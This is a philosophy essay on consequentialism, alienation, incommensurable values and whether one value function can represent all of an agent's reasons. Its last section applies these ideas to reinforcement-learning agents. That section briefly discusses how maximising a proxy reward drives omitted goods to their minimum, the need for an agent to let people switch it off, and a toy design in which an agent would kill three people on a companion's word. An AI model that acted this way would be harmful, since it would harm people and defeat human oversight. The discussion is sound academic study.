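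*The Alienation Objection*, part of an online introduction to utilitarianism, describes another reply: utilitarian motives can include direct concern for individuals. On this view, a utilitarian visitor can want the patient to feel better for the patient's own sake, and want the same for everyone else, without having to care about an abstract "greater good". This answers the charge that he sees the patient only as a place to produce happiness, but it does not explain why a friend should visit this patient rather than a slightly sadder stranger in the next bed.

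In *Indirect consequentialism, friendship, and the problem of alienation*, Cocking and Oakley (1995) argue that Railton mislocates the problem. A consequentialist may never think about the general good while spending time with a friend, but still be disposed to end the friendship if it stops serving that good. They think the conditions governing a relationship help determine what kind of relationship it is, so changing the consequentialist's motives is not enough. For example, someone who would drop a companion for losing their money is not much of a friend, even if they rarely think about money when the two are together.

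Railton can reply that ordinary relationships also have conditions, often moral ones. But the kind of condition matters. Someone who ends a friendship because the friend has turned out to be cruel is responding to something about the friend, unlike someone who ends it because their time would do more good elsewhere. Juan's love is less fragile than this suggests, since he would not reconsider his marriage every time he heard of a greater need. Still, a husband who would leave only to do more good elsewhere has a less personal commitment than one who would leave only if the marriage itself broke down.

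Stocker adds that people who come to believe that love needs further justification can go on loving only through something like self-deception. Railton's tennis player seems to be a counterexample, because he knows that his devotion to the game helps him win. However, he is devoted to a game rather than to a person like Linda, who might mind why she is loved.

### Wanting to do what is right

Michael Smith has a related objection to the desire to do what is right simply because it is right. In *The Moral Problem* (1994), he asks why good people's motives tend to change when their moral beliefs do. For example, someone who has always supported one political party may become convinced that it would be right to vote for another, and then want to do so. One explanation is that good people have a basic desire to do whatever is right, and acquire their other moral desires from it. Smith thinks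 this misrepresents good people, who care directly about honesty, justice, and the welfare of their children and friends. Caring about these things only because it is right to do so would, he says, be a fetish. He compares this attitude to that of the husband in Williams's example, who also has a moral thought where he should have a more direct concern.

Hallvard Lillehammer replied in *Smith on Moral Fetishism* (1997) that this desire is not always a fault. He describes a father who discovers that his son is a murderer and tells the police because he judges it right. It is far from obvious that the father would be a better person if he had a more direct desire to turn his son in.

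The desire to do right also helps when affection fails. Stocker himself allows, in a note, that when love is fading, duty can secure a minimum of what love normally provides. Railton thinks that moral reflection can be useful even when love is strong, since a loving spouse may be overprotective and a loving parent may favour one child.

So Smith's charge is much more convincing against people whose only basic moral concern is to do right than against people who, like Juan, also care directly about their friends. Smith has in mind someone like the hospital visitor, who tries to do his duty and seems to want nothing else.

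### Karnofsky on maximisation

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, raised a practical version of these worries in a 2022 essay called *EA is about maximization, and maximization is perilous*. He argued that effective altruists (EAs) are trying to maximise something they cannot reliably define or measure, and about which they disagree. In his view, maximising one thing means being ready to sacrifice everything else for it, which is a terrible idea unless one is really sure that it is the right thing. He thought effective altruists mostly avoided the dangers, but he credited their good judgement and moderation for this, not the ideas themselves.

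Later that year the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been a prominent supporter of effective altruism. Karnofsky afterwards stood by most of the essay, but said that he would now be less reassuring about how to avoid the pitfalls, and that he was not sure what to do about them.

The scientist Michael Nielsen observes that many effective altruists advise against taking maximisation too far, even though the usual definitions of effective altruism, such as using evidence and reason "to do the most good possible", are inherently maximising. He therefore distinguishes stronger and weaker versions, according to how far someone accepts maximisation.

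Failing to compare options carefully enough is also a danger. Donors who settle for the first decent charity they find may do far less good than they could have done with an hour's research. They can do this research without turning every decision into a search for the best possible option.

People can recommend moderation for two different reasons. The first is the belief that moderate people do more good in the long run, because they keep their promises, stay healthy and do not talk themselves into fraud. Parfit and Railton would regard this as advice about procedure, and a person who is moderate for this reason still aims to do the most good. The second is the belief that things besides doing good matter. Karnofsky's warning about choosing the wrong thing to maximise applies here, since maximising more skilfully will not correct for leaving out something important.

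### What a better procedure cannot cure

An agent who aims at moral value can therefore fail in two separate ways. One is to get less moral value than was available, as John might if his impersonal way of thinking damages his marriage. The other is to get all the moral value available and still not do what there is most reason to do overall. Some invented numbers, which add moral and nonmoral value together, show the difference:

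| How the agent lives | Moral value | Nonmoral value | Overall value |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Calculates moral value at every choice | 60 | 10 | 70 |
| Follows the habits and affections that produce the most moral value | 90 | 20 | 110 |
| Also makes some room for personal projects for their own sake | 85 | 50 | 135 |

Moving from the first way of life to the second adds 30 units of moral value, so a moral maximiser has every reason to do it. The third is the best overall, but it has 5 units less moral value than the second, so a moral maximiser who calculates correctly would not choose it.

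This assumes that some value is nonmoral. But Railton suggests that the morally right act is the one that contributes most to a weighted sum of nonmoral goods, such as happiness, knowledge, autonomy and beauty. Juan's enjoyment of his marriage therefore already counts towards what he morally ought to do, and the best act overall will differ from the morally best one only if some goods have a different weight overall than they have morally.

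Railton thinks this can happen. In a footnote, he considers someone who could do what is right only by going against a person or project so central to their life that doing so would devastate them. He says acting wrongly may then be the most reasonable thing to do, "because of what matters to particular individuals". If so, even a sophisticated consequentialist who met the moral standard perfectly could sometimes act against the balance of reasons. To avoid this, the agent would have to give some considerations more weight than the moral standard does, and would then no longer be aiming at moral value alone.

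## Whether one function can represent all of an agent's reasons

An agent who maximises only moral value ignores nonmoral reasons, which also matter. The natural fix is to maximise a function that counts every reason, moral and nonmoral, so that the option with the highest value is always the best act overall. If normative pluralists are right that there is no overall ought, this function would have nothing to represent. Even if they are wrong, a single function may not be able to represent all of an agent's reasons.

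### One value and one ranking

A value function needs only a ranking of the options, so it can exist even if love, knowledge and justice are not all forms of a single value, such as happiness. Some people distrust value functions because they doubt that all these goods are forms of one value, and they may be right about that.

Two values are incommensurable if no common unit measures them. Two options are incomparable if no positive comparison holds between them, such as that one is better or that they are equally good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* (2007) illustrates the difference with a square. Before the ancient Greeks recognised irrational numbers, they could not say exactly how much longer a square's diagonal is than its side, but they could see that it is longer. Chang (2017), in *Hard Choices*, points out that options can be incommensurable without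 being incomparable. No unit measures what apple pie and a lifetime achievement each contribute to someone's well-being, but the achievement obviously contributes more.

Someone can therefore believe in many values and still rank options overall. In *Dimensions of Value*, Hedden and Muñoz defend the hypothesis that how things compare overall depends only on how they compare along several dimensions of value. They start from the principle that an option is better overall than any option it dominates. For example, entering the contest was better overall for Gyges because it dominated his other options.

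Believing in only one value also doesn't guarantee a complete ranking. Parfit thought there were no precise truths about which of two ordeals is worse when they differ greatly in both length and intensity. If he was right, even someone who cares only about avoiding pain may face options that can't be ranked.

### What a value function requires

A value function *V* represents a ranking if *V*(*a*) ≥ *V*(*b*) exactly when *a* is at least as good as *b*. The order of numbers is complete and transitive, so the ranking must be too. A ranking is complete if, for any two options, at least one is at least as good as the other. It is transitive if, whenever *a* is at least as good as *b* and *b* is at least as good as *c*, *a* is at least as good as *c*. Stuart Rachels and Larry Temkin have argued that "better than" is not always transitive, but most philosophers in this debate assume that it is.

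These two properties are enough if there are finitely many options. One can let *V*(*a*) be the number of options that *a* is at least as good as, counting *a* itself. With three options and no ties, the best gets 3, the next gets 2 and the worst gets 1. If the options form an endless list, one can give the first a weight of 1/2, the second 1/4, the third 1/8 and so on, and let *V*(*a*) be the total weight of the options that *a* is at least as good as.

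Numbers chosen in this way show only the order of the options. An option with a value of 3 need not be three times as good as one with a value of 1, and cubing every number would leave the ranking unchanged. Measuring how much overall value someone loses by choosing the morally best act requires a function in which the sizes of the differences are meaningful as well as the order.

When options vary continuously, even a complete and transitive ranking may have no function that represents it. If finitely many quantities describe each option, a further condition, continuity, guarantees that such a function exists. Continuity requires that if a series of options gets closer and closer to some option *a*, and every option in the series is at least as good as *b*, then *a* is at least as good as *b*. Similarly, if *b* is at least as good as every option in the series, it must be at least as good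 as *a*.

Absolute priority for moral value violates this condition. Suppose the employee with the pay rise can give any fraction of it to charity and can spend a free evening at home or at the theatre. Giving more is always morally better, and going to the theatre is nonmorally better than staying at home. If moral value has absolute priority, giving slightly more than half and staying at home is better than giving half and going to the theatre, however small the extra gift. But as the extra gift shrinks to nothing, the first option approaches giving half and staying at home, which is worse than giving half and going to the theatre.

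The economist Gérard Debreu used an example with this structure in 1954 to show that some complete and transitive rankings have no value function. Write *V*(*m*, 0) for the value of giving *m* and staying at home, and *V*(*m*, 1) for the value of giving *m* and going to the theatre. The proof has four steps:

1. For each *m*, the theatre is better, so *V*(*m*, 1) > *V*(*m*, 0). There is therefore a gap between these two numbers.
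2. If *m*′ is larger than *m*, then *V*(*m*′, 0) > *V*(*m*, 1), because moral value comes first. So the gaps for different gifts never overlap.
3. Every gap contains a rational number, which is a ratio of two whole numbers. Since the gaps do not overlap, each gift has a rational number of its own.
4. But there are more real numbers between 0 and 1 than there are rational numbers, so there are not enough to go round. No such function *V* exists.

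This result has limited practical importance. If the employee can give only whole pennies, a function can represent the ranking by assigning 2*p* to giving *p* pennies and staying at home, and 2*p* + 1 to giving *p* pennies and going to the theatre. Even when no function can represent the ranking, the employee still has a best option, which is to give everything and go to the theatre.

### Weights that change with context

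The simplest overall function adds up reasons with fixed weights. It would work if atomism were true. Atomism is the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's term for the view that a feature that is a reason in one situation has the same weight in every other. Holists deny this, holding that context can strengthen or weaken a reason, and even disable it or turn it into a reason for the other side.

Holists' most widely endorsed argument concerns special relationships. Suppose you can save either Christy or both Amelia and Bedelia. If each life has a fixed weight of 10, you ought to save the two. But if Christy is your child, you may save her instead, and perhaps you must. Holists explain this by saying that being her parent amplifies your reason to save her. If it triples that reason's weight, saving her has a weight of 30, against 20 for saving the other two.

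This rules out a function that gives every life a weight of 10, but not every function. One could describe the options more fully, including who is whose parent, and let *V* depend on the whole description. An atomist could get the same total by treating parenthood as a separate reason with a fixed weight of 20. The function would be the same in both cases, so we cannot use it to tell which explanation is correct.

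Particularists such as Jonathan Dancy think that reasons depend on context in ways no finite set of principles could capture. A function could still exist in the mathematical sense, since an infinite table assigning a number to every possible option would count as one, but nobody could write it down.

### Restating moral theories as rankings of outcomes

Some philosophers think that a ranking of outcomes can capture any plausible moral theory, even one on which more than outcomes seems to matter. Restating a theory this way is called consequentialising it. Suppose a theory forbids murdering one person even to prevent other people from committing five murders. An impartial ranking would presumably rank one murder as better than five. Hurley's review of *Commonsense Consequentialism* explains that Portmore instead ranks outcomes by whatever makes acts right or wrong on the original theory.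 My ranking then puts the outcome in which I commit one murder below the outcome in which others commit five. If the theory also forbids me to commit one murder today to stop myself from committing two tomorrow, my ranking must depend on the time as well.

These rankings differ from person to person. In his *Précis* of the book, Portmore imagines choosing between saving his daughter and ensuring that a stranger saves the stranger's daughter, who is slightly more gifted and would contribute slightly more good to the world. Each father has more reason to want his own daughter to live. Each person might still have a single ranking of their own.

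James Dreier has defended the claim that every plausible moral view has a consequentialist counterpart that agrees with it about every act. Campbell Brown (2011), in *Consequentialize This*, replies that if every moral theory could be restated as a consequentialist one, consequentialism would be empty. He defines consequentialism precisely, starting from the idea of maximising the good, and argues that several kinds of theory cannot be restated to fit the definition.

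A fixed ranking cannot reproduce some theories. If a theory implies that every option in a moral dilemma is wrong, no ranking of finitely many options will match it, because at least one option always comes top. Kamm's case of the café and the burning building raises another problem. If you can only save the child or watch, both are permissible, so a maximising rule must rank them equally. But if you could also keep your promise to meet a friend, saving the child is still permissible and watching is not. Saving the child must therefore rank above watching, which contradicts the tie.

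A consequentialiser could remove the contradiction by replying that watching when you could have kept a promise is a different outcome from watching when you could not. But if we may always divide outcomes more finely to fit the verdicts, it is hard to see how any verdict could count against the claim that people ought to maximise.

S. Andrew Schroeder, in *Consequentializing and Its Consequences*, thinks that even if we can consequentialise a theory, it is more important to ask whether we should. A ranking that matches a theory's verdicts may not explain them. When I make someone a promise, that person has a claim on me, and this seems to be why I ought to keep it. Hurley doubts that we can properly understand this as a reason to want as many of my promises kept as possible. *The Consequentializing Argument Against...Consequentializing?* (2022) goes further and argues that Aristotelian virtue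 ethics and Kantian ethics cannot be consequentialised.

Portmore thinks his ranking does explain which acts are right. In his view, because our acts affect how the world goes, our reasons to act come from our reasons to want it to go one way rather than another. For example, I have more reason to choose a savings account that pays 2% than one that pays 1%, because I have more reason to want the larger balance. Hurley accepts that some reasons work like this but sees no need to conclude that all of them do. An opponent of Portmore's view could agree that the act I have most reason to perform always leads to the outcome I have most reason to want, but hold that I have reason to want the outcome because I have reason to perform the act.

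If Hurley is right, an agent who maximised a consequentialised function might always act correctly, but nobody could construct the function without first working out in some other way what there is most reason to do.

### The small-improvement argument

A different difficulty is that the ranking may not be complete. Chang imagines tasting lemon sorbet and apple pie. They are delicious in such different ways that neither tastes better to you. Adding whipped cream improves the pie, but you may still find that the improved pie tastes neither better nor worse than the sorbet. If A is the pie, A+ is the pie with cream and B is the sorbet, her argument is as follows:

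1. A is neither better nor worse than B.
2. A+ is better than A.
3. A+ is not better than B.
4. If A and B were equally good, we could substitute B for A in step 2, and A+ would be better than B. This contradicts step 3, so A and B are not equally good.
5. So A is not better than B, worse than B or equally good.

All the comparisons must be in the same respect, which here is how good the desserts taste to you now. The same reasoning applies to more important choices. Joseph Raz compares a career as a lawyer with one as a clarinettist, and a slightly higher salary does not seem enough to settle which is better.

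If the argument succeeds, no single function can represent the ranking. Any function must give A a higher number than B, a lower number or the same number. A higher or lower number would contradict step 1, and the same number would rank A+ above B.

One reply is that one option is better than the other or they are equally good, but we do not know which. This is hard to believe about the desserts, since nobody knows better than you how they taste to you. Chang makes the same point about a choice between a week of severe pain and a year of moderate headaches, where you are the authority on which hurts more. She also thinks that we can be certain enough for practical purposes without knowing. Someone who is fairly sure that they turned off the kitchen lights need not go back to check, but they would need to be much surer that they had not left a baby in the car.

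Even if step 5 is true, A and B might be incomparable rather than on a par. Chang's argument for parity uses Mozart and Michelangelo, neither of whom seems more creative than the other. Imagine a series of sculptors, each slightly less creative than the last, from Michelangelo down to one who is plainly less creative than Mozart and therefore comparable with him. Chang thinks that such a small difference in one respect could never make comparable artists incomparable, so she works back up the series and concludes that Mozart and Michelangelo are comparable too. Critics have questioned this step, since many small differences can add up to a large one. Chang needs the argument only to show that options are on a par, because one function would also be too few if they were incomparable.

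### Whether the gaps are only vagueness

John Broome thinks that apparent cases of parity are really cases of vagueness. In a line of legal careers running from terrible to wonderful, some near the middle may seem on a par with a particular musical career. If they are on a par with it, it is false that they are better than it and also false that they are worse. Broome thinks both claims are instead neither true nor false, like the claim that a borderline bald man is bald.

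Broome's argument depends on what he calls the collapsing principle: if it is false that *y* is better than *x*, and not false that *x* is better than *y*, then *x* is better than *y*. Suppose a zone of parity had a blurred upper edge. At that edge there would be a legal career for which it is false that the musical career is better, but neither true nor false that the legal career is better. By the collapsing principle, the legal career would be better, so the edge would not be blurred. Since Broome thinks the edge must be blurred, he concludes that there is no zone of parity.

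Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl (2023), in *The case for comparability*, also favour vagueness but reject Broome's principle. They imagine a sculptor soldering a bronze crown onto a bronze statue, when it is indeterminate whether the crown is part of the statue yet. The original bronze is not heavier than the statue, and it is not determinately false that the statue is heavier than the original bronze. So, by Broome's principle, the statue is heavier than the original bronze. By similar reasoning, the original bronze and the crown together are heavier than the statue. This would mean that only some of the crown was part of the statue, which is absurd.

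Their own argument starts from ordinary reasoning. If Taylor's paper is not as good as Kyle's, it seems to follow that Kyle's is better. But this inference could fail if the two papers could be on a par, because Taylor's might then be neither as good as Kyle's nor worse. They think the same holds for all comparatives, including "more reason", so their conclusion would apply to what people have most reason to do.

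A second argument against parity is harder to dismiss. It seems obvious that a good career is better than one that is not. Suppose there is a series of musical careers that differ only in salary, each paying $10 more than the last. Somewhere in the series, a career *x* that is not good is followed by a career *x*+ that is good. If small improvements usually fail to settle comparisons between musical and legal careers, there should be some legal career *y* that is neither better nor worse than either of them. But *y* is better than *x* if it is good, and worse than *x*+ if it is not. Believers in parity must either deny that good careers are always better than careers that are not good, or claim that parity disappears without explanation at the boundary.

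Dorr and colleagues explain the small-improvement argument by suggesting that people who say neither career is better often mean that neither is *definitely* better. They also note that the argument would sound odd in everyday life. If the chair of a hiring committee says that two candidates have equally good CVs, it would be pedantic to object that one more term of teaching would then have made one of them better.

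Chang replies to such proposals that vagueness would make hard choices too easy. If it is indeterminate whether someone is bald, we can settle the matter however we like, but people choosing a career do not think they can stipulate which one is better. This contrast is less clear than it looks, because it can also be vague whether a career is good, and people disagree about that just as seriously.

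Carlson and Risberg replied to Dorr and colleagues in 2024. One possible response is that an argument about English comparatives cannot settle how reasons are structured. Dorr and colleagues themselves accept that logicians can use "at least as strong as" to mean "entails", which makes many pairs of propositions incomparable, but they deny that the phrase is then a genuine comparative. Someone could similarly introduce a relation of being favoured by reasons and leave open whether it is complete. But they would have to explain why an agent should be guided by this relation if it can differ from what there is more reason to do.

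### Using more than one function

Whether the gaps come from parity or vagueness, a set of functions can represent them. Suppose moral value *M* and nonmoral value *N* both matter, but there is no precise fact about their relative weight. The set might contain two functions, one that gives moral value a weight of 0.6 and nonmoral value a weight of 0.4, and another that reverses these weights. One option beats another if both functions give it a higher number.

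| Option | *M* | *N* | 0.6*M* + 0.4*N* | 0.4*M* + 0.6*N* |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 8 | 3 | 6.0 | 5.0 |
| Improved A | 8.5 | 3 | 6.3 | 5.2 |
| B | 3 | 8 | 5.0 | 6.0 |
| C | 5 | 4 | 4.6 | 4.4 |

Improved A beats A because it has a higher number in both columns. But neither A nor improved A beats B, and B beats neither of them. This is the pattern in the small-improvement argument. A larger improvement that raised A's moral value above 10.5 would make A beat B.

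Both functions rank C below all the other options, so the set rules it out. Dominance would not rule it out, because C has more nonmoral value than A and more moral value than B. The two functions therefore settle more comparisons than a list of advantages and disadvantages would, but fewer than a single function would.

The table is compatible with different explanations. A defender of parity can say that neither function is uniquely correct and that A and B are on a par. A defender of vagueness can say that A is better, B is better, or they are equally good, but that it is indeterminate which of these is true. If the problem is ignorance, one exact weighting is right, but we do not know which.

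The set can also show that maximising moral value is a mistake. Suppose another option has a moral value of 9 and a nonmoral value of 0. The two functions give it 5.4 and 3.6, so improved A beats it, but someone who maximised *M* alone would still choose it. One can therefore know that an agent gives too little weight to nonmoral reasons without knowing exactly how much weight they deserve.

### Choosing an option that no other beats

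If no option is at least as good as every alternative, an agent cannot choose the best. The economist Amartya Sen proposes a weaker rule, which requires only that the agent choose an option that is not worse than any other. In the table, this rule permits both B and improved A. Portmore's dual-ranking theory applies a similar rule to two rankings, because a single ranking cannot show both which acts are permissible and which of those are better.

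Isaac Levi's rule is stricter, because it requires an option to be best according to at least one of the relevant considerations. Suppose we add a compromise, D, with 5.3 units of each kind of value, so that both functions give it a value of 5.3. Sen's rule permits D because neither alternative beats it on both functions. Improved A scores only 5.2 on one, and B scores only 5.0 on the other. Levi's rule forbids D because improved A comes top on one function and B on the other. It is not obvious which verdict is right, since someone might reasonably want a life that did fairly well in both respects.

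Neither rule determines which functions belong in the set. If the weights could be as unequal as 0.9 and 0.1, in either direction, Sen's rule would permit even C in the original table, because C is better than A and improved A when nonmoral value has nearly all the weight, and better than B when moral value does. To decide how wide the set should be, we have to decide how much morality could matter compared with everything else, which is what the function was supposed to determine.

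Sen's rule can also permit a series of choices that together leave someone worse off. Someone who has the improved version of A may exchange it for B, since improved A does not beat B. Later they may exchange B for the original A, since B does not beat A, and so end up with something worse than they started with. Broome sees no puzzle if the person has changed their mind and repudiates the earlier choice. With careers, there is also a good reason not to keep switching, because a career usually goes well only if one sticks to it.

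Chang's solution is that when the reasons we are given don't settle a choice, we can create new ones by committing ourselves to an option. Someone who commits to music then has a new reason to remain a musician. Anders Herlitz objects that choosing in two steps can make a decision depend on options that the person would not choose anyway. Suppose someone first sets aside any option that another beats, then chooses among the rest by whim, preferring A to B and B to improved A. If all three are available, improved A beats A, so the person chooses B. Without improved A, nothing beats A, so the person chooses A.

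## Artificial agents given a value function to maximise

People can choose between careers without writing down a value function, but the designers of artificial agents often have to specify one. In reinforcement learning, a program acts in an environment, and a reward function assigns a number to each action according to the situation and the result. Through trial and error, the program learns a policy, or rule for choosing actions, that maximises its expected total reward.

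A reward function can fail because it leaves out something that matters. Even a complete one can fail if the things it includes don't combine into a single number. Designers need to know which problem they have, because adding more considerations fixes only the first.

### Functions that leave something out

In 2020 the computer scientists Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell proved a result about agents whose goals omit some of what matters. Neth restates it in *Against Proxy Optimization*. In their model, a state of the world consists of several features, such as the amounts of happiness and beauty in it. True value depends on all the features, but the agent maximises a proxy that depends on only some of them and rises whenever any of those increases. All the features draw on one limited budget, and each has a lowest possible level.

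If the agent pushes the proxy to its maximum, every omitted feature ends up at its lowest level. The proof is short:

1. Suppose the proxy is at its maximum, but some omitted feature is above its lowest level.
2. Reduce that feature slightly. The proxy stays the same, because it does not depend on this feature, and some of the budget becomes free.
3. Spend what you have saved on a feature in the proxy. The proxy rises.
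4. So the proxy was not at its maximum after all.

In one of Neth's examples, true value is the sum of happiness *x* and beauty *y*. Neither can fall below zero, and the budget constraint is 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. The best state within that budget has about 3.32 units of each. An agent that maximises happiness alone gets about 4.25 units of happiness and no beauty. This lowers true value from 6 to 4.25 if the world started with 3 units of each, but raises it from 4 to 4.25 if the world started with 2 units of each, even though all the beauty is lost.

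Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell tried to specify when maximising a proxy does harm. Their condition, Compactness, is roughly that feasible gains in some features cannot make up for an unlimited shortfall in another. Given Compactness, there is always some feature omitted from the proxy whose lowest level could be low enough for maximising the proxy to do any given amount of damage. Neth objects that the lowest level may not be that low, for example when the world starts with 2 units of each feature. Compactness also excludes every measure of true value that has a lower bound, but maximising a proxy can surely do harm even if there is a limit to how bad things can get.

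Neth proposes two other conditions. Minimal Balance holds if every state with the highest true value the budget allows has some omitted feature above its lowest level, so maximising the proxy fails to produce the best state. Actual Balance, which is stronger, holds if some omitted feature is above its lowest level now and every affordable state with that feature at its lowest level would be worse than the present one. Maximising the proxy is then worse than doing nothing. For example, a university department that rewards only the number of papers its members publish may end up with many insignificant papers and be worse off than when it started.

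Moral value can be a proxy of this kind. In the earlier example of someone with ten free hours, moral value depended only on the hours given to aid, so maximising it left no leisure. Suppose the person starts by keeping all ten hours. If an hour of aid is worth 6 units, giving all ten lowers overall value from about 63 to 60, so Actual Balance holds. If an hour of aid is worth 60 units, giving all ten raises overall value to 600, so Actual Balance fails. Minimal Balance still holds, because keeping a few seconds would be best.

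So the argument against proxies depends on how much the omitted features matter and on how good things are already. Neth supports Actual Balance by suggesting that the world is at least somewhat well-rounded, but this is less plausible where things are going very badly. The theorem also concerns only where the agent ends up, not how soon it gets there. It does not apply to a function that includes every feature but gives some of them the wrong weight. Railton's view suggests that moral and overall value depend on the same goods and differ only in how they weight them. If so, the theorem does not show that maximising moral value would drive any of these goods to its lowest level.

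Chang argued in 2025 that no non-evaluative measure can stand in for a value across a wide range of circumstances, according to Cheng's *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium*. For example, a hiring program that looks for CVs like those of current staff may reject good applicants because they come from a different demographic group. If Chang is right, adding more measurable features will not solve this problem.

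One remedy is to keep changing the proxy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell showed that, given Compactness, an agent can reach the best state if its proxy always includes the features that currently matter most and least, and no other feature changes. But people who could measure all this would have little need for a proxy. Neth prefers stopping the agent as soon as true value starts to fall. This requires only a sense of whether things are getting better or worse, but the damage may take time to appear, and the agent has to let people switch it off.

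### Separate functions for morality and self-interest

Even if a function includes everything that matters, a reward is a single number, whereas reasons come in different kinds. In *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, Knoks and Slavkovik (2026) give the example of going for a run, which is uncomfortable but good for your health, and smoking, which is pleasant but bad for it. Rewards of 3 for the run and 1 for the cigarette might rank them correctly, but they would not show the reasons for and against each.

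Knoks and Slavkovik ask when we can call an agent's behaviour moral. The usual approach is to have people train the agent or give it feedback. Knoks and Slavkovik object that the resulting behaviour may not carry over to new environments, and that the only available justification for the agent's choices is that they maximised the reward.

Their own account begins with self-interest. Textbooks often describe the reward as the agent's own, so for the sake of illustration they treat it as a measure of how well things go for the agent. An action with a positive reward is then good for the agent, taken on its own. But prudentially, the agent ought to follow the policy with the highest expected total reward, which may include some actions with negative rewards, just as a fitness plan includes uncomfortable runs. Morality has the same structure but needs its own reward function, because the policy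 that is best for the agent may be morally terrible. On this account, an action is morally right if it belongs to a policy that maximises *moral* reward.

They apply this account to three designs. The earliest, by David Abel and colleagues, is called Cake or Death. An agent does not know whether it is ethical to bake a cake for three people or to kill them, but it can ask a companion before acting. Baking earns a reward of 1 if baking is ethical, and killing earns 3 if killing is ethical. If the two possibilities are equally likely and a wrong guess earns nothing, the agent asks first, because asking has an expected reward of (1 + 3)/2 = 2, compared with 1.5 for killing at once and 0.5 for baking at once.

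Knoks and Slavkovik approve of the "true ethical utility function" in this design, because it gives moral terms something to apply to. But they find the morality it represents very odd, since in one of the two situations the morally best act is to kill three people. They also say the agent acts morally only by accident, because it aims at expected reward and not at moral reward. This criticism seems unfair, because the agent's only reward is a moral one, and maximising its expected value is a reasonable response to not knowing what is right. Parfit's rescuer, who goes west because that saves more lives on average, does much the same. It is more worrying that the agent would kill three people because a companion said it was ethical.

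Ritesh Noothigattu and colleagues wanted a program that would score well at Pac-Man without eating ghosts, even though eating a "scared" ghost earns 200 points. They trained one policy to maximise the score and another to follow a reward function they had inferred from demonstrations of the behaviour they wanted. A further component chose between them at each moment. Knoks and Slavkovik argue that there is no basis for calling this program's behaviour moral or immoral, because it has no moral reward function. The inferred rewards mix a penalty for eating ghosts with credit for ordinary success in the game, so they measure neither morality nor self-interest.

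This verdict assumes that morality must be something an agent could maximise. "Don't eat ghosts" could instead be a constraint, like a duty not to kill, and we could check whether the program obeys it without scoring its policies. Knoks and Slavkovik themselves accept that researchers who begin by stipulating moral norms can clearly test for moral behaviour by checking whether the agent complies. Their complaint about the mixed rewards still stands, because we cannot tell from the numbers which part is supposed to be moral.

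The third design, by Manel Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues, comes closest to what Knoks and Slavkovik want. It has a separate reward function for each of several values and ranks the values in a strict order. The agent first maximises the reward for the highest value, then uses the next value to choose among the remaining policies, and so on. One of the values, "achievement", represents the agent's individual objective and can rank anywhere but first. Knoks and Slavkovik like the separate functions because they can represent different kinds of moral reason, but they object that the order never changes. A child's welfare matters more than a promise to meet a friend for dinner if the child is drowning, but in other situations the promise might matter more.

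There is evidence that people do not follow a fixed order either. *The Constitutional Coverage Trilemma in AI Governance* (2026) reports a study in which participants faced each conflict between values twice, with the options reversed the second time. Even the choices they made both times did not reduce to a fixed ranking of the values. The result concerns what people choose, not what they ought to choose, but it fits the holist view that the weight of a reason depends on context.

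Knoks and Slavkovik also think that achievement belongs to self-interest, not morality. If an agent ranks it above any moral value, they say, the agent will sometimes sacrifice morality to its own goal. But if the agent ranks it last, every moral value has absolute priority over it. In Joan's position, such an agent would move to New York for a slightly cleaner beach, however much better its prospects were in Dallas. Knoks and Slavkovik regard ranking achievement higher as immoral because they equate the morally right policy with the one that maximises moral reward, which rules out supererogatory acts. If morality sometimes permits less than the best, an agent can pursue its own goals without acting wrongly, even when another act would be morally better.

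### Choices that an optimiser cannot rank

An agent with several reward functions still has to choose an action when they conflict. *The Specification Trap* (2025) lists three options: the agent can weight the functions, choose arbitrarily or ask a human. According to the paper, weighting assumes a common measure that does not exist, choosing arbitrarily means no longer trying to follow human values, and humans cannot decide every case.

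In *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, Wang (2026) asks whether an agent could recognise that it faced a hard choice. Wang calls two options incommensurable if neither is better and they are not equally good, which covers both parity and incomparability. The main example comes from Jean-Paul Sartre, whose student had to choose between joining the Free French to fight the Nazis and staying with his elderly mother. Wang thinks the choice would have been hard even if the student had known exactly how much difference he would make in each place.

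Engineers often combine several objectives into one score. The planning software in a self-driving car typically adds up weighted terms for safety, comfort, progress and energy use, and picks the path that scores best. Any two paths either differ in score or tie, so nothing in the software corresponds to a hard choice. Engineers set the weights by trying them in test scenarios, and Wang says nobody claims the weights express a defensible view about how to distribute risk.

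Another method is to list all the options that no alternative dominates. Researchers simulated hundreds of policies for distributing donated livers in the United States and left policymakers to choose among the undominated ones. But such a list cannot show which choices are hard. If the options were to prevent the Holocaust or have a piece of cake, both would be on the list, since each is better in some respect. Options that are equally good overall can also appear on it. Wang calls this failure to recognise incommensurability the Identification Problem.

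A language model may well describe the student's choice as hard. Wang argues that this does not avoid the problem, because the model is predicting text and not weighing options that matter to it, so it is at most an adviser. This argument is less convincing when the model can act. If it books a traveller a flight to Lisbon instead of Barcelona, it has settled where the traveller will go, whatever happens inside it. Wang's better argument is that research on how language models choose has not tested for incommensurability. Some studies assume that a model either prefers one option or is indifferent, and the others examine conflicts between principles, which can arise in easy choices too.

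The Identification Problem matters partly because developers often train agents on people's choices. Someone's choice of Lisbon does not by itself show whether they preferred it all along, picked it arbitrarily, or came to prefer it after thinking hard. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) raises a similar doubt about making people choose between pairs of options, since a forced answer can hide an unresolved conflict between a person's own values. Wang also thinks we would distrust a person who found the student's choice easy, and might distrust a machine for the same reason. But Wang concedes that people have long let ordinary computer programs make decisions without expecting them to find any choice hard.

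Wang tentatively proposes giving an agent several reward models with slightly different weights and treating a choice as hard when the models rank the options differently. This puts the idea of a set of value functions into practice. The rankings would often still differ after a small improvement to one option, as the small-improvement argument requires. However, they would also differ if one set of weights were correct and the designers did not know which. Wang rejects a different test for hard choices, based on how evenly an agent spreads its probabilities over the options, because it cannot distinguish incommensurability from uncertainty. Comparing the reward models' rankings cannot distinguish them either, unless the designers already know that more than one set of weights is acceptable.

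Sometimes an agent can avoid a hard choice by thinking more about it. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) considers an agent with two values, one favouring doing A and the other favouring not doing A. If the agent works out its values and options in more detail, it may discover a version of A that dominates both original options. The student might find a way to help the Resistance from his mother's home. The paper proves that, under its assumptions, there is some chance of such a discovery, but the chance might be very small.

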